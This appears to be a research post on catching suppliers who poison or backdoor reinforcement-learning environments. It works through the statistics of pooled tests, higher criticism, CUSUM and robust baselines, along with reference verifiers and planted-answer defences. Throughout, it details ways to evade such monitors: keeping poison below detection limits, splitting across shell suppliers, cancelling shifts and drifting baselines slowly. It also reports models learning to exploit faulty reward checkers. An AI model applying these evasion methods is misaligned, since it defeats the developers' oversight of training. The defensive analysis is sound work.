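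A larger catalogue can also help the supplier at first. *Explaining the Bag Gain in Batch Steganography*, by Dworetzky and Fridrich, studies a sender who hides a fixed average amount of data per image. As the batch grows, detection typically becomes harder, then levels off, and only later becomes easier as the square-root law takes effect. Detection is harder at first because larger batches are more likely to contain some of the unreactive images, which can hold most of the data. A supplier with a few dozen varied environments may still be in the range where adding more makes detection harder.

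### A few heavily poisoned environments

A supplier may prefer to tamper with a handful of environments and leave the rest alone. The average is then a poor test. If the scores of ten out of 400 environments shift by 2.5, the pooled score rises by only 25/20, or 1.25, and each of the ten has a 31% chance of exceeding a threshold of 3. There are more high scores than there should be, but neither the pooled score nor the per-environment threshold measures this excess directly.

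The *higher-criticism* test does. It converts each z-score into a *p-value*, the probability that an honest environment would score at least as high, and sorts them from smallest to largest as p₍₁₎, p₍₂₎ and so on. It then computes

HC = max √n (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)), usually over the smaller half of the p-values

At each significance level, the test compares the share of environments with p-values below that level to the share expected by chance. In the example, about 0.54 environments would be expected to exceed a z-score of 3 by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.73, and tampering raises the expected number to 3.6. That excess is about 4.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.25 for the average score. Because the test takes the largest excess over many levels, even honest data often give a value of 2 or more, so the developer has to set the alarm threshold by simulation.

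Donoho and Jin, who took the idea from a story that the statistician John Tukey told in his lectures, proved how well it works in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004). Write the number of poisoned environments as n^(1−β), with β between ½ and 1, and the shift in each as √(2r ln n). For normally distributed scores, detection is possible for large n only if r exceeds a boundary:

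r* = β − ½ for β up to ¾, and r* = (1 − √(1 − β))² above that

Below the boundary, every test eventually becomes no better than guessing. Above it, a likelihood-ratio test that knows β and r makes almost no errors, and higher criticism does equally well in the limit without knowing either. For 10,000 environments, the boundary falls roughly here:

| Poisoned environments | Shift in each | Total shift | Average pooled score |
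|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.35 | 54 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 21 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 2.81 | 8 | 0.08 |

By comparison, a supplier who spread the fault over all 10,000 environments could reach a total of 100 at a pooled score of 1. So against a good test, concentrating the fault reduces the total but allows a much larger shift in each poisoned environment, which may suit a supplier whose fault must be strong in one place to work. The apparent conflict with Ker's result probably arises because his detector often made extreme errors, so a single large reading was weak evidence. Large readings are rare when errors are normally distributed, which makes each one stronger evidence.

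Reward data may not be well-behaved enough for this test, which depends on accurate estimates of very small p-values from honest environments. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the developer thinks, about 32 of 10,000 honest environments will score above 3 instead of the expected 13.5, which will look like an excess of five standard deviations over the expected count. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Arias-Castro and Wang, 2013) develops alternatives that only require the honest distribution to be symmetric, so a developer can use the low scores to estimate how common high ones should be. Pass rates near zero or one are unlikely to be symmetric, because they can move further in one direction than the other.

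Tampering can also change how widely scores vary. Donoho and Jin's review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), describes work showing that this has a surprisingly strong effect on the boundary. Higher criticism is optimal in many problems with a single score, but according to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021), it is unclear whether it can be adapted to be optimal when a monitor records several scores for each environment. A developer could combine the scores into one distance from normal and compute the p-value from that, though this isn't guaranteed to be the best choice.

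### How much poison is enough

The square-root law limits how much poison a supplier can hide, but this helps the developer only if the supplier needs to hide more than the limit allows. In steganography, someone who hides data in a constant share of each picture eventually exceeds the limit, but a supplier may need only a fixed amount of poison, which could stay below it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found evidence of this in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 were enough for every size of model, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the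 smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

The number of poisoned samples also mattered more than their percentage of the training data when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests after a trigger. In another experiment, the model needed more poisoned samples when many were packed into the same training batch. The researchers suspect that a model has to take a certain number of separate learning steps on poisoned data. If so, spreading the poison thinly could make it more effective as well as hide it. However, continued training on clean text gradually weakened one backdoor.

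If the total shift a backdoor needs is constant, a larger catalogue makes the supplier's task easier. Suppose the backdoor needs a total shift of 30, and the supplier accepts a pooled score of 1. With 400 independent environments, the supplier can reach a total shift of only 20, so the backdoor isn't possible. The limit reaches 30 at 900 environments and keeps rising as the catalogue grows. With a correlation of 0.01, about 255 environments are enough.

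A modest number of poisoned tasks might not come near the limit. For example, a supplier might have 400 environments of 500 tasks each, with a fault in 250 tasks that raises their pass rate from 30% to 100%. If all 250 are in one environment, its pass rate rises to 65%, a z-score of about 4.4, and testing that environment separately will probably catch the fault. If they are in 250 different environments, each pass rate rises by only 0.14 points. The z-scores still rise by a total of 4.4, but the pooled score is 0.22, which is practically undetectable. With only 50 tasks per environment, the same 250 poisoned tasks would give a pooled score of about 2.2. Recording pass rates for small groups of tasks may therefore help, as long as those groups don't vary much more than whole environments do.

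It is unclear whether a near-constant number of poisoned examples is enough to plant a backdoor in reinforcement learning. Souly and colleagues studied attackers who control documents or worked examples, which a model learns from even if it would never have produced them itself, whereas a verifier can reward only behaviour that the model already shows at least occasionally. Guo and colleagues succeeded with 200 poisoned prompts, but their training sets were too similar in size to show whether 200 would still be enough in a much larger one. Until someone tests this, a developer should not assume that a supplier's small share of a training run is protection, or that the square-root limit is low enough to stop a backdoor.

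### One supplier under several names

A pooled test on each supplier gives a dishonest one a reason to pose as several. Dworetzky and Fridrich's sender sets a limit on how many images she will ever send from one account and abandons the account when she reaches it. A supplier could do something similar with subsidiaries or resellers. If it divides n environments equally among m names, each name can carry a total of c√(n/m) undetected, and together they carry

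T = c√(mn)

400 environments allow a total of 20 under one name, 40 under four names and 80 under 16, at a pooled score of 1. Pooling gives no protection if every environment has its own name, because the developer is then testing each one separately.

Pooling the names restores the evidence, giving a joint score of 2 for the four names and 4 for the 16. But the developer has to know which names belong together. Testing the whole market would dilute the evidence. If the four names are among 40 suppliers of equal size, the score for all 40 is only 0.63.

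Testing every combination of suppliers doesn't solve the problem, because running more tests requires a higher threshold to avoid false alarms. There are 91,390 ways to choose four suppliers from 40, and holding the overall false-alarm rate at 1% would require a threshold of up to about 5.2 for each group. Even testing 100 suppliers separately requires a threshold of about 3.7 instead of 2.3 for the same overall rate. Bash and colleagues analysed a milder form of this problem, in which the observer doesn't know which of T time slots a sender will use. The observer has to watch every slot and raise the threshold accordingly, so the sender can hide about √(log T) times as much.

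Other information about the suppliers would narrow the search considerably. Ownership records, shared code, common hosting and overlapping staff could each justify a few groupings, which the developer would choose before looking at the rewards. When one supplier buys another, as Mercor has done, the developer should test their combined history as well as each separate history. Inspecting environments at random depends less on correct grouping, and spreading a fault more widely gives inspectors more places to find it.

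### Faults that leave the score alone

Pooling can amplify a small shift, but if e is zero, the pooled score is zero for any number of environments. Wang, Arumugam and Bloch include a radio equivalent in their list of exceptions to the square-root law. A sender with several antennas can sometimes direct a signal so that it cancels out at the observer's receiver, and the hidden traffic can then grow in proportion to n. They also distinguish covert communication, where the observer expects silence, from *stealth*, where the sender imitates normal traffic. The law usually doesn't apply to stealth. A supplier is in the same position as a stealthy sender if its tampered environments have exactly the same distribution of scores as honest ones, or if it poisons prompts without affecting their pass rates.

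An imperfect match is easier to detect when environments are pooled. The faulty verifier described earlier matched an honest one only when accuracy was 40%. At 80% accuracy, it gave its environment a z-score of about −0.4. One such environment would pass unnoticed, but 100 of them would have a pooled z-score of about −4.

The supplier could avoid this by mixing environments in which the fault raises the pass rate with others in which it lowers it. The shifts then cancel in the average, and the developer has to test the squares of the z-scores instead. A shift of e in either direction raises the mean of z² by e², while the standard deviation of an honest z² is √2. The pooled score of the squares is therefore about e²√(n/2), and holding it at 1 gives a total, ignoring signs, of

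T = 2^(1/4) · n^(3/4)

For 400 environments this is about 106, compared with 20 when all the shifts go the same way. For 1,600 it is about 301, compared with 40. A developer who could predict the direction of each shift could reverse the sign of the scores with negative shifts before adding them up, which would restore the lower limits. For random verifier errors, the direction depends on the model's true accuracy, so an independent estimate of accuracy would make the pooled test much stronger.

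## Moving the detector's baseline slowly

Pooling limits a supplier only while the monitor's baseline stays fixed. The developer has to keep updating it, because new models start from higher pass rates, suppliers replace easy tasks with harder ones, and changes to the training recipe alter how fast curves climb. Detectors in other fields also go out of date. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) cites a test on two recordings from one industrial testbed. Normal behaviour had changed so much between them that a detector trained on the older recording was useless on the newer one until it was retrained. But a monitor that keeps learning also learns from tampered figures, so a supplier can make them count as normal.

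### A drift that never raises an alarm

A common way to update a baseline b is exponential weighting, which moves it a fixed fraction λ of the way towards each new figure x:

new b = b + λ(x − b)

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the monitor raises an alarm when the figure x is more than 3 away from the baseline b, with everything measured in units of the normal spread. Both start at zero, and a supplier then raises the figure by 0.25 at every step. This widens the gap between them by 0.25 a step, while each baseline update closes a tenth of it. The two effects cancel when the gap reaches 0.25/0.1, or 2.5, so it never grows beyond that. The monitor raises no alarm, although the figure has moved by 25 after 100 steps. A baseline frozen at the start would have triggered an alarm at step 13, when the figure reached 3.25.

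This calculation ignores noise, and noise makes the drift harder to hide. If every figure has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 2.5 triggers an alarm in about 31% of checks, so the supplier has to go more slowly. A drift of 0.05 a step leaves a gap of only 0.5, which triggers a high-side alarm in about 0.7% of checks, compared with 0.2% for an honest environment. The figure still moves by 25, but over 500 steps instead of 100.

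A pass rate can't always move 25 units. If the unit is the eight-point spread between environments used in earlier examples, 25 units would be 200 percentage points. If the monitor compares an environment with its own history, the unit might be the sampling error of 2.3 points, and 25 units would take the pass rate from 30% to about 87%. A model that learns the tasks honestly can also produce a rise that large.

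A slower update rate forces the supplier to drift more slowly to avoid detection. Without noise, the monitor misses any steady drift below 3λ a step, so lowering λ to 0.02 reduces the limit from 0.3 to 0.06. But the monitor would then also raise alarms on honest environments whose figures change by more than 0.06 a step for ordinary reasons, because the rate of change alone does not distinguish a market trend from an attack.

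### Boiling the frog

Security researchers call this kind of attack "frog-boiling", after the folk tale that a frog will stay in a pot if the water heats slowly enough. One target was the *network coordinate system*, which gives every computer in a network a position in an imaginary space, so that the distance between two positions predicts how long a message takes to travel between them. The file-sharing program Vuze used one. Designers had added filters that discarded outlying reports, and the frog-boiling attack defeated such filters with false reports that did not look like outliers.

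Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, studied a detector that monitors an internet backbone for floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a victim. The detector retrains every week, using principal component analysis on a week of data to learn the few patterns in which traffic on the network's links usually rises and falls together. It raises an alarm when too much of the current traffic falls outside those patterns. The attacker prepares by adding extra traffic, called chaff, to the route he intends to flood later, so that the detector learns large swings on that route as part of the normal pattern.

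The data came from Abilene, an American research network with 144 routes, measured every five minutes. In the strongest one-week attack, chaff that raised average link traffic by 10% caused the detector to miss 38% of floods, ten times the share it missed without poisoning. This attacker could see and add traffic everywhere and knew future traffic levels. Rubinstein and colleagues call this unrealistic and included the case to find the limits of the method. An attacker who saw only one link did less well, but Rubinstein and colleagues still considered that attack a success.

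Rubinstein and colleagues' gradual attack starts with a little chaff and adds more each week. The detector removes anything it has flagged before it retrains, but the chaff it missed stays in the data and makes the retrained detector more tolerant of the larger amount that follows. They report that the gradual attack can reach miss rates as high as the one-week attacks with far less chaff, but it takes longer.

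The researchers tested the slow poisoning attack on simulated traffic with a stable weekly pattern. Real Abilene traffic changed so much over six months that the detector did not work reliably from one week to the next, even without an attack. They regard the attack's success in the simulation as strong evidence, because stable traffic should be easy for a detector. The problem with the real data may matter just as much for reward monitoring, since environments and models change quickly and a monitor may perform poorly before any supplier tries to mislead it.

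Their replacement detector, ANTIDOTE, measures spread by the *median absolute deviation* instead of the variance:

MAD = 1.486 × median of |rᵢ − median(r)|

The factor 1.486 makes the result match the standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold from medians, and allows for more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts. A few extreme values can shift a mean or a variance much more than a median.

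For example, nine honest environments might have pass rates of 0.18, 0.22, 0.26, 0.28, 0.30, 0.32, 0.34, 0.38 and 0.42. A limit three standard deviations above the mean is about 0.53. If the developer adds two tampered environments at 0.60 without checking them, that limit rises to 0.77 and the monitor accepts both. A limit based on the median and the MAD rises only from 0.48 to 0.59, so it still flags both. The median-based limit also starts lower here, so it would produce more false alarms on honest environments.

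Rubinstein and colleagues report that ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as the original detector on clean data and far better on poisoned data. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a book chapter by four of the same researchers, adds that ANTIDOTE keeps a significantly lower false-alarm rate when poisoned.

Robust statistics protect against a minority of bad figures, but all the figures in an environment's own history may be bad. In the drift example, the median of the previous ten figures would trail the newest one by only 1.375, so it would follow the supplier more closely than the exponentially weighted baseline did.

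### How the supplier's share limits the damage

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) works out how far an attacker can shift the average in a detector that compares each new point with the average of past ones. The detector accepts any point within a fixed radius of the average and adds it to the data. The attacker knows everything about the detector but can influence it only by contributing points that it accepts. His best strategy is to place every point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction he wants the average to move.

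How far an attacker can move the baseline depends on how much data the detector keeps. If it starts with n points and keeps everything, i attack points move the average by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. If it keeps only a fixed number n, they move it by i/n. With n at 1,000, moving the average by three radii takes 3,000 points against the fixed memory but at least 19,086 against the unlimited one. Exponential weighting is equivalent to a fixed memory with n = 1/λ, which is only ten in the drift example. New data hardly affects a detector with unlimited memory, so it resists attackers but is also slow to follow legitimate change.

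Both results assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. Suppose instead that he supplies a share ν, and that honest points keep arriving around the original average. His points pull the average outwards with a strength proportional to ν. Once the average has moved by D radii, the honest points pull it back with a strength proportional to (1 − ν)D. The movement stops when the two are equal:

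D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the average by at most 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. The limit rises to 0.25 radii with 20% of the data and to one radius with half of it.

In the formula the detector accepts all honest points. In practice, once the average has moved, some honest points fall outside the radius, and rejecting them weakens the pull back. Kloft and Laskov therefore suggest that the detector return to a safe earlier state and stop learning if its false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α. The bound then becomes

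D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν at 15% and α at 0.5%, this is 0.182 instead of 0.176. They also propose holding new data back, perhaps for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate. A developer could similarly leave new environments' figures out of the baseline until it has inspected some of them.

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on real requests to a web server and 20 kinds of attack. Their formula predicts that an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. In a simulation of one attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, the attacker failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. These thresholds are low partly because all 20 attacks already lay within 0.18 radii of the accepted region.

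The formula is a strong reason not to judge an environment only against its own history. The supplier provides all the data in that history, so ν is 1 and D has no limit.

### A detector that resisted

Some detectors that keep learning are not easy to mislead. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried to poison a detector for industrial equipment, using data from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a series of sensor readings and then reconstructs them. It treated a poor reconstruction as an anomaly. They chose ten attacks from the data. In each, an intruder falsifies a sensor's readings, for example by reporting a low water level so that a tank overflows. The simulated attacker knew the detector's weights and retraining schedule, but every false reading had to pass the detector before it could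 enter the training data.

None of the ten attacks succeeded at its original size. Four got through when Kravchik and Shabtai scaled them down to between about a third and 70% of that size, and one of these was then so small that it needed no poisoning. Adding two related readings to the model blocked three of the four, and halving the alarm threshold blocked the other. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that physical laws tie the readings together, so a false water level disagrees with the measured flow, and that their network had too few adjustable parameters to learn the attack without also getting normal data wrong.

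The following year's paper, written with Biggio, is less reassuring. Kravchik and colleagues report that the same two methods of generating poison worked on both synthetic and real industrial data, and they discuss countermeasures. They also point out that hiding the retraining schedule gives limited protection, because an attacker can estimate the longest likely interval between retrainings and space out the false readings to match. Together, the two papers suggest that the size of the attack and the number of related readings matter more than whether the detector uses a neural network.

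No physical law ties an environment's pass rate to its learning speed. A supplier who writes both the tasks and the verifier may be able to shift the two together, so that the environment simply looks easier. Related readings would protect a reward monitor better if they came from another source, such as a scorer the supplier did not build.

### Adding up small deviations

A simple threshold forgets each deviation as soon as the check is over. A *cumulative sum* test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total S of the deviations z:

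new S = max(0, S + z − k)

The test raises an alarm when S exceeds h. Here k is an allowance that the test subtracts at every step, not the alarm threshold it stood for earlier. Because S never falls below zero, a supplier's long run of low figures does not offset later high ones.

If T steps pass without an alarm, the deviations add up to at most kT + h. With an allowance k of 0.5, an h of 5 and 100 steps, this limit is 55. A threshold of 3 applied to each step separately would allow a total of up to 300 over the same 100 steps.

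The comparison also holds for a baseline that moves at each step by λ times the deviation. With λ at 0.1, the threshold allows the baseline to move by up to 30 in 100 steps, while the CUSUM allows up to 5.5. In the example with a drift of 0.25 a step, the CUSUM raises an alarm at step 10, even though the baseline follows the drift. With a frozen baseline, it raises the alarm at step 8, five steps before the threshold does. The CUSUM does not stop a slower supplier. A drift of 0.05 a step leaves a gap of 0.5, which the allowance cancels exactly, so without noise S stays at zero indefinitely.

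The extra sensitivity doesn't add false alarms if honest deviations are independent and follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, a CUSUM with these settings gives a false alarm about once in 930 checks, compared with about once in 740 for a threshold of 3 that also tests only for high figures. Rewards don't fit this assumption well, because most of the spread between honest environments is permanent. An honest environment that is always one standard deviation above its peers adds 0.5 to S at every step and raises an alarm at step 11. About 16% of honest environments are at least that high.

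A developer could avoid these alarms by measuring each environment's usual distance from its peers and subtracting it before running the test. The CUSUM would then detect only changes made after delivery, as the test of homogeneity does, so finding a fault built in from the start would still require comparing the environment with others.

### When a supplier helps to define normal

Comparing an environment with its peers in the same training run removes much of the need to update a baseline from history, because a new model or training recipe affects them all together. But a supplier of many environments also supplies many of the peers, and Kloft and Laskov's formula applies to the supplier's share of them.

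In the running example, with an honest mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.08, suppose the monitor accepts anything up to three standard deviations above its baseline. A supplier places all its own pass rates at the upper limit, which raises the baseline, and repeats this until the limit stops moving. If the monitor keeps the spread fixed at 0.08, the limit ends here:

| Supplier's share of peers | Limit with a mean baseline | Limit with a median baseline |
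|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 40% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.78 | None |

The median does better until the supplier reaches half the group, when the honest environments no longer hold it in place.

If the monitor recalculates the standard deviation as well, the protection from a mean baseline nearly disappears. Suppose a share ν of the peers all have the same extreme pass rate. However extreme it is, their z-score always stays below

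√((1 − ν) / ν)

because they inflate the standard deviation that the monitor judges them by. At a share of 10% this equals 3, so a supplier with a tenth of the peers could never set off an alarm at a threshold of 3, and would not even need to move slowly. A monitor that recalculates its spread should therefore use a robust measure such as the MAD.

The environments that widen the spread need not be faulty. F-Secure's *Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* describes a security system where many computers contribute to a shared picture of normal behaviour, and one participant reports many rare but unrelated events. These fill up the unusual end of the scale and shift the thresholds for everything, including the attack planned for later. A supplier might similarly deliver sound environments with very erratic curves. Inspection would find nothing wrong with them, so the developer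 should limit each supplier's weight in the baseline even if its environments pass.

A stricter precaution is to judge each supplier against a baseline computed only from other suppliers' environments. This *leave-one-supplier-out* baseline reduces the supplier's direct share to zero. In the table, a supplier with 40% of the peers would face a limit of 0.54 instead of 0.70. The precaution works only if the developer also leaves out companies with the same owner.

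Leaving out a supplier raises the false-alarm rate because fewer peers remain. With 20 honest peers and normally distributed pass rates, errors in the estimated mean and spread raise the rate at a threshold of 3 from 0.27% to about 0.9%. If one supplier built eight of the 20, excluding that supplier raises the rate to about 1.5%. The remaining peers may also be less suitable. If one company builds most of the spreadsheet environments on the market, there are few others to compare them with, and its honest work may look abnormal next to coding tasks.

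A dishonest supplier's figures would still enter its competitors' baselines. If it supplies 40% of a competitor's peers and holds its own pass rates at 0.54, it raises that competitor's mean baseline to about 0.40. An honest pass rate of 0.15 then has a z-score of −3.1 instead of −1.9, and the monitor flags the wrong company. With a median baseline the score is about −2.8, which does not raise an alarm, so it makes sense to combine the two precautions. Neither precaution removes the supplier's influence through the model itself, because training the model on the supplier's environments can change its pass rates on everyone else's.

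### What to freeze, and for how long

A frozen baseline gives a supplier the least room to drift, but it soon produces false alarms if the market is changing. If honest figures rise by 0.05 a step, half of all honest environments will be above a threshold of 3 by step 60. A developer who responds by raising the threshold gives the supplier the same extra room.

As a compromise, the developer can let the baseline update but also compare it with a frozen copy. In the drift example, an alarm set to go off when the baseline moves more than 2 from the copy would do so at step 16, three steps later than with a fully frozen baseline. A person must then decide whether the change was legitimate before making a new copy. Once the baseline is keeping pace with legitimate change of 0.05 a step, this review would be needed every 40 steps. The decision is easier if other suppliers' environments have moved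 by a similar amount, while movement that comes mostly from one company is a reason for suspicion.

Whether the baseline needs updating also depends on what the developer measures. If it measures a frozen model's pass rate on fixed tasks, the baseline can stay frozen too. But a frozen model becomes less useful as suppliers deliver harder tasks, since a pass rate of zero contains very little information. When the developer replaces the model with a stronger one, running both on the same environments would show how much of the difference in pass rate comes from the new model. If the developer started a new baseline at each replacement without this comparison, it would accept as normal any drift since the last one.

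## Checks that the supplier cannot see or predict

Pass rates and learning curves are easy to mimic because a supplier can estimate both before delivery. A developer can make mimicry harder by measuring something the supplier cannot predict, or can predict but not control. Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) argued for unpredictability in intrusion detection. They applied Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a key is public. If each installation has its own key, and the key changes the detector enough, an attacker gains little from knowing how the detector works in general.

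In Wagner and Soto's terms, a detector with key s accepts a set of behaviours Aₛ, and the attacker does not know s. To be certain of escaping, the attacker needs a harmful behaviour that lies in all of the sets at once:

M ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ A₃ ∩ … ≠ ∅

Passing with every possible key is at least as hard as satisfying one known detector, and usually much harder. An attacker willing to take risks can settle for passing with most keys. But if an environment passes with 90% of the keys and the developer draws a fresh key for each of ten checks, it passes all ten only 35% of the time.

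### Scoring a sample of attempts twice

A *reference verifier* is a second scorer that the developer builds independently of the supplier. The developer runs it on a random sample of training attempts and counts how often its verdict differs from the supplier's. This count can expose a fault that leaves the pass rate unchanged. For example, the faulty verifier that matched an honest verifier's total reversed 4% of the rewards.

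If a fraction f of rewards is wrong, a random sample of n attempts contains at least one wrong reward with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the fraction of poisoned attempts, f, is 4%, a sample of 100 attempts has a 98% chance of including at least one poisoned attempt, and a sample of 74 has a 95% chance. If neither the reference verifier nor honest suppliers' verifiers ever erred, a single disagreement between the reference verifier and a supplier's verifier would show that something was wrong.

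But honest verifiers often make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers reject 7–14% of right answers in mathematics and 42–65% in general science, though they rarely accept wrong ones in mathematics. In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers were given the same correct answers, written in different forms, and accepted between 54% and 95% of them. Programming tests tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong programs. The original tests for one set of short programming tasks accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected, but only about half of those programs were wrong. The larger set had wrongly rejected the other half, and a developer who used it as a reference would have unfairly blamed the original tests for accepting them.

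Suppose the supplier's verifier and the reference disagree on a share d of attempts when nobody has tampered. Reversing a reward turns an agreement into a disagreement, but also turns a disagreement into an agreement. If tampering reverses a random fraction f of rewards, the new rate is

d + f(1 − 2d)

With d at 3% and f at 4%, the rate rises to 6.8%. A sample of 100 attempts from an honest environment now contains at least one disagreement 95% of the time, so the developer has to compare rates. About 590 attempts are enough to detect the tampering 98% of the time with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The developer would expect 18 disagreements from an honest environment and 40 from the tampered one, and would raise an alarm at 28. The sample grows quickly as honest disagreement becomes more common:

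| Honest disagreement | With 4% of rewards reversed | Attempts to re-score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 100 |
| 3% | 6.8% | 590 |
| 10% | 13.2% | 1,900 |
| 27% | 28.8% | 11,400 |

The last row roughly matches what a developer would get from the language-model judge in the earlier mathematics test if the model being trained were right 40% of the time. Such a judge is easy to set up but makes a poor reference.

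Checking the disagreements by hand reduces the required sample again. With 3% honest disagreement, 100 attempts from the tampered environment produce about seven disagreements. If a person works out which verifier was right in each, the chance of finding at least one reversed reward is again about 98%. A confirmed error does not prove tampering, since honest suppliers' verifiers contain errors too, but several errors that all favour the same kind of answer are worth investigating.

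These figures assume that the sampled attempts are independent, but attempts at the same task are not. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors within groups of eight attempts, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. At that correlation, eight attempts provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, so about 2,800 attempts would be needed instead of 590. Taking one attempt from each of 590 groups avoids the problem.

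The developer also needs to know d. Errors can depend heavily on difficulty. One model that judged answers without a reference solution rejected 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them got stronger. A developer should therefore estimate d on honest environments of similar difficulty and repeat the estimate for each new model. If honest rates for comparable environments range from 3% to 7%, a rate of 6.8% is not suspicious, however large the sample.

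### Running the second scorer during training

Part of this procedure already exists as a way to correct for honest errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, send a random fraction q of the rejected answers to a small language model, which acts as a court of appeal. If the rule-based checker accepted P answers and the model overturns F of the rejections it reviews, the estimated share of right answers that the checker rejects is

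β = (F/q) / (F/q + P)

Suppose a checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and the developer sends 10% of the rejections to appeal. If the model overturns four of those 60, the checker has probably rejected about 40 correct answers in all, and β is 40/440, or 9%.

The estimate assumes that every accepted answer is right. This is reasonable for an untampered rule-based checker, but a supplier who wants to teach a bad habit would probably do it by making the checker accept wrong answers. A developer looking for tampering therefore has to re-score accepted answers as well. Cai and colleagues also use the estimated error rate to adjust the training updates. The adjustment assumes that errors are equally likely for all right answers, and they note that some bias remains when errors depend on the content, as errors from a deliberate fault would.

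Running the second scorer takes little time compared with training. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that consults a small model after every rejection and makes each training step 6% longer, and re-scoring a few hundred attempts would add much less. Most of the work is in building an independent verifier for each kind of task. Using several language models instead adds little accuracy because they make similar mistakes. In one test, nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

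A supplier can also hide a fault behind mistakes that its verifier and the reference share. If both are language models that accept confident nonsense, a fault that rewards confident nonsense causes no disagreement between them. A reference that works differently would share fewer of these mistakes. For instance, it could run a program that the supplier's verifier only reads.

Very small faults escape detection because finding them takes too many samples. A fault that affects one reward in 1,000 would take about 3,900 samples to find if honest verifiers never disagreed, and about 640,000 if they disagreed 3% of the time.

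Once the reference verifier has exposed a fault, occasionally training on its scores does not undo the damage. Gupta and Joshi note that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a perfect verifier had to replace the faulty one at every second step to keep accuracy from collapsing, and the model still kept producing the feature that the faulty verifier rewarded. Training on the reference's scores also rewards the model for exploiting the reference's errors, and some language models used as judges will approve an answer that consists of a single colon. The developer would then need another verifier to check the reference.

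### Planting known answers

A sample of the model's own attempts may contain few examples of the behaviour that worries the developer, so the developer can instead submit answers that show it and see how the verifier rewards them. In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea against customers of companies that offer reinforcement learning as a service. The customer supplies the tasks and the reward function, while the company generates the answers and updates the model, so the customer has much the same powers as an environment supplier who hosts the verifier. Huang and colleagues first showed that a reward function that favoured harmful answers could undo a model's safety training for as little as $20 on the commercial service Tinker. One open model's score on HarmBench, a standard test of harmfulness, rose from 0.25 to 79.2.

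In their defence, the company has a second model that it has trained to comply with harmful requests. For each task, the model in training writes 24 answers, and the company secretly replaces six with answers from the harmful model. It sends all 24 to the customer's reward function and computes the *reward divergence*:

δ = mean reward of the planted answers − mean reward of the others

If δ is zero or positive, the company reverses the sign of the rewards in that group, so the update pushes the model away from what the customer wanted to reward. The update does not include the planted answers.

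In the main experiment, 20% of the tasks were harmful and the rest were an honest number game. A 3-billion-parameter model's harmfulness score rose from 6.75 to 28.6 without the defence, but ended at 6.8 with it. The model learned the game at least as well with the defence, reaching 95.7% accuracy compared with 91.9% without it. On an online shopping task, the defence lowered the harmfulness score from 61.1 to 22.0, but the results were less steady, with a standard deviation of 14 over three runs. The defence added 3.8% to training time and 47% to memory use, mostly because the harmful model has to stay loaded.

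The test missed fewer than 10% of the groups that the harmful reward function had scored. It also flagged up to 75% of honest groups early in training, because a model that cannot yet do the task gets a reward of zero for nearly everything, and the test counts ties as positive. These false alarms did not harm training, since reversing the sign of equal rewards changes nothing. But they would make the test useless as a warning about a supplier, so a developer would have to ignore ties and look for a positive δ over many groups.

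Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance of missing a harmful reward function:

2·exp(−m·g² / 2C²)

In this formula, m is the number of planted answers or other answers, whichever is smaller, g is the expected reward divergence, and C is the highest possible reward. With six planted answers, a C of 10 and a g of 6, the limit is 68%, far above the measured rate. The limit is more useful with larger samples. For pass-or-fail rewards and a g of 0.5, it falls below 5% with 30 planted answers and 30 others.

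They then tried an attacker who knows about the defence and sets the highest rewards in each group to zero, assuming these belong to planted answers. At its best setting, this attack raised the miss rate from about 5% to 31%, but the model became no more harmful because the attacker had also zeroed the rewards of harmful answers from the model in training, which weakened the attack. A single planted answer gave less protection, with a harmfulness score of 6.1 under the ordinary attack and 13.7 under the adaptive one.

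This attacker identified planted answers only by their rewards. A verifier could also look at writing style, since the planted answers come from a different model. Huang and colleagues leave other adaptive attacks to future work, and they tested the defence on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

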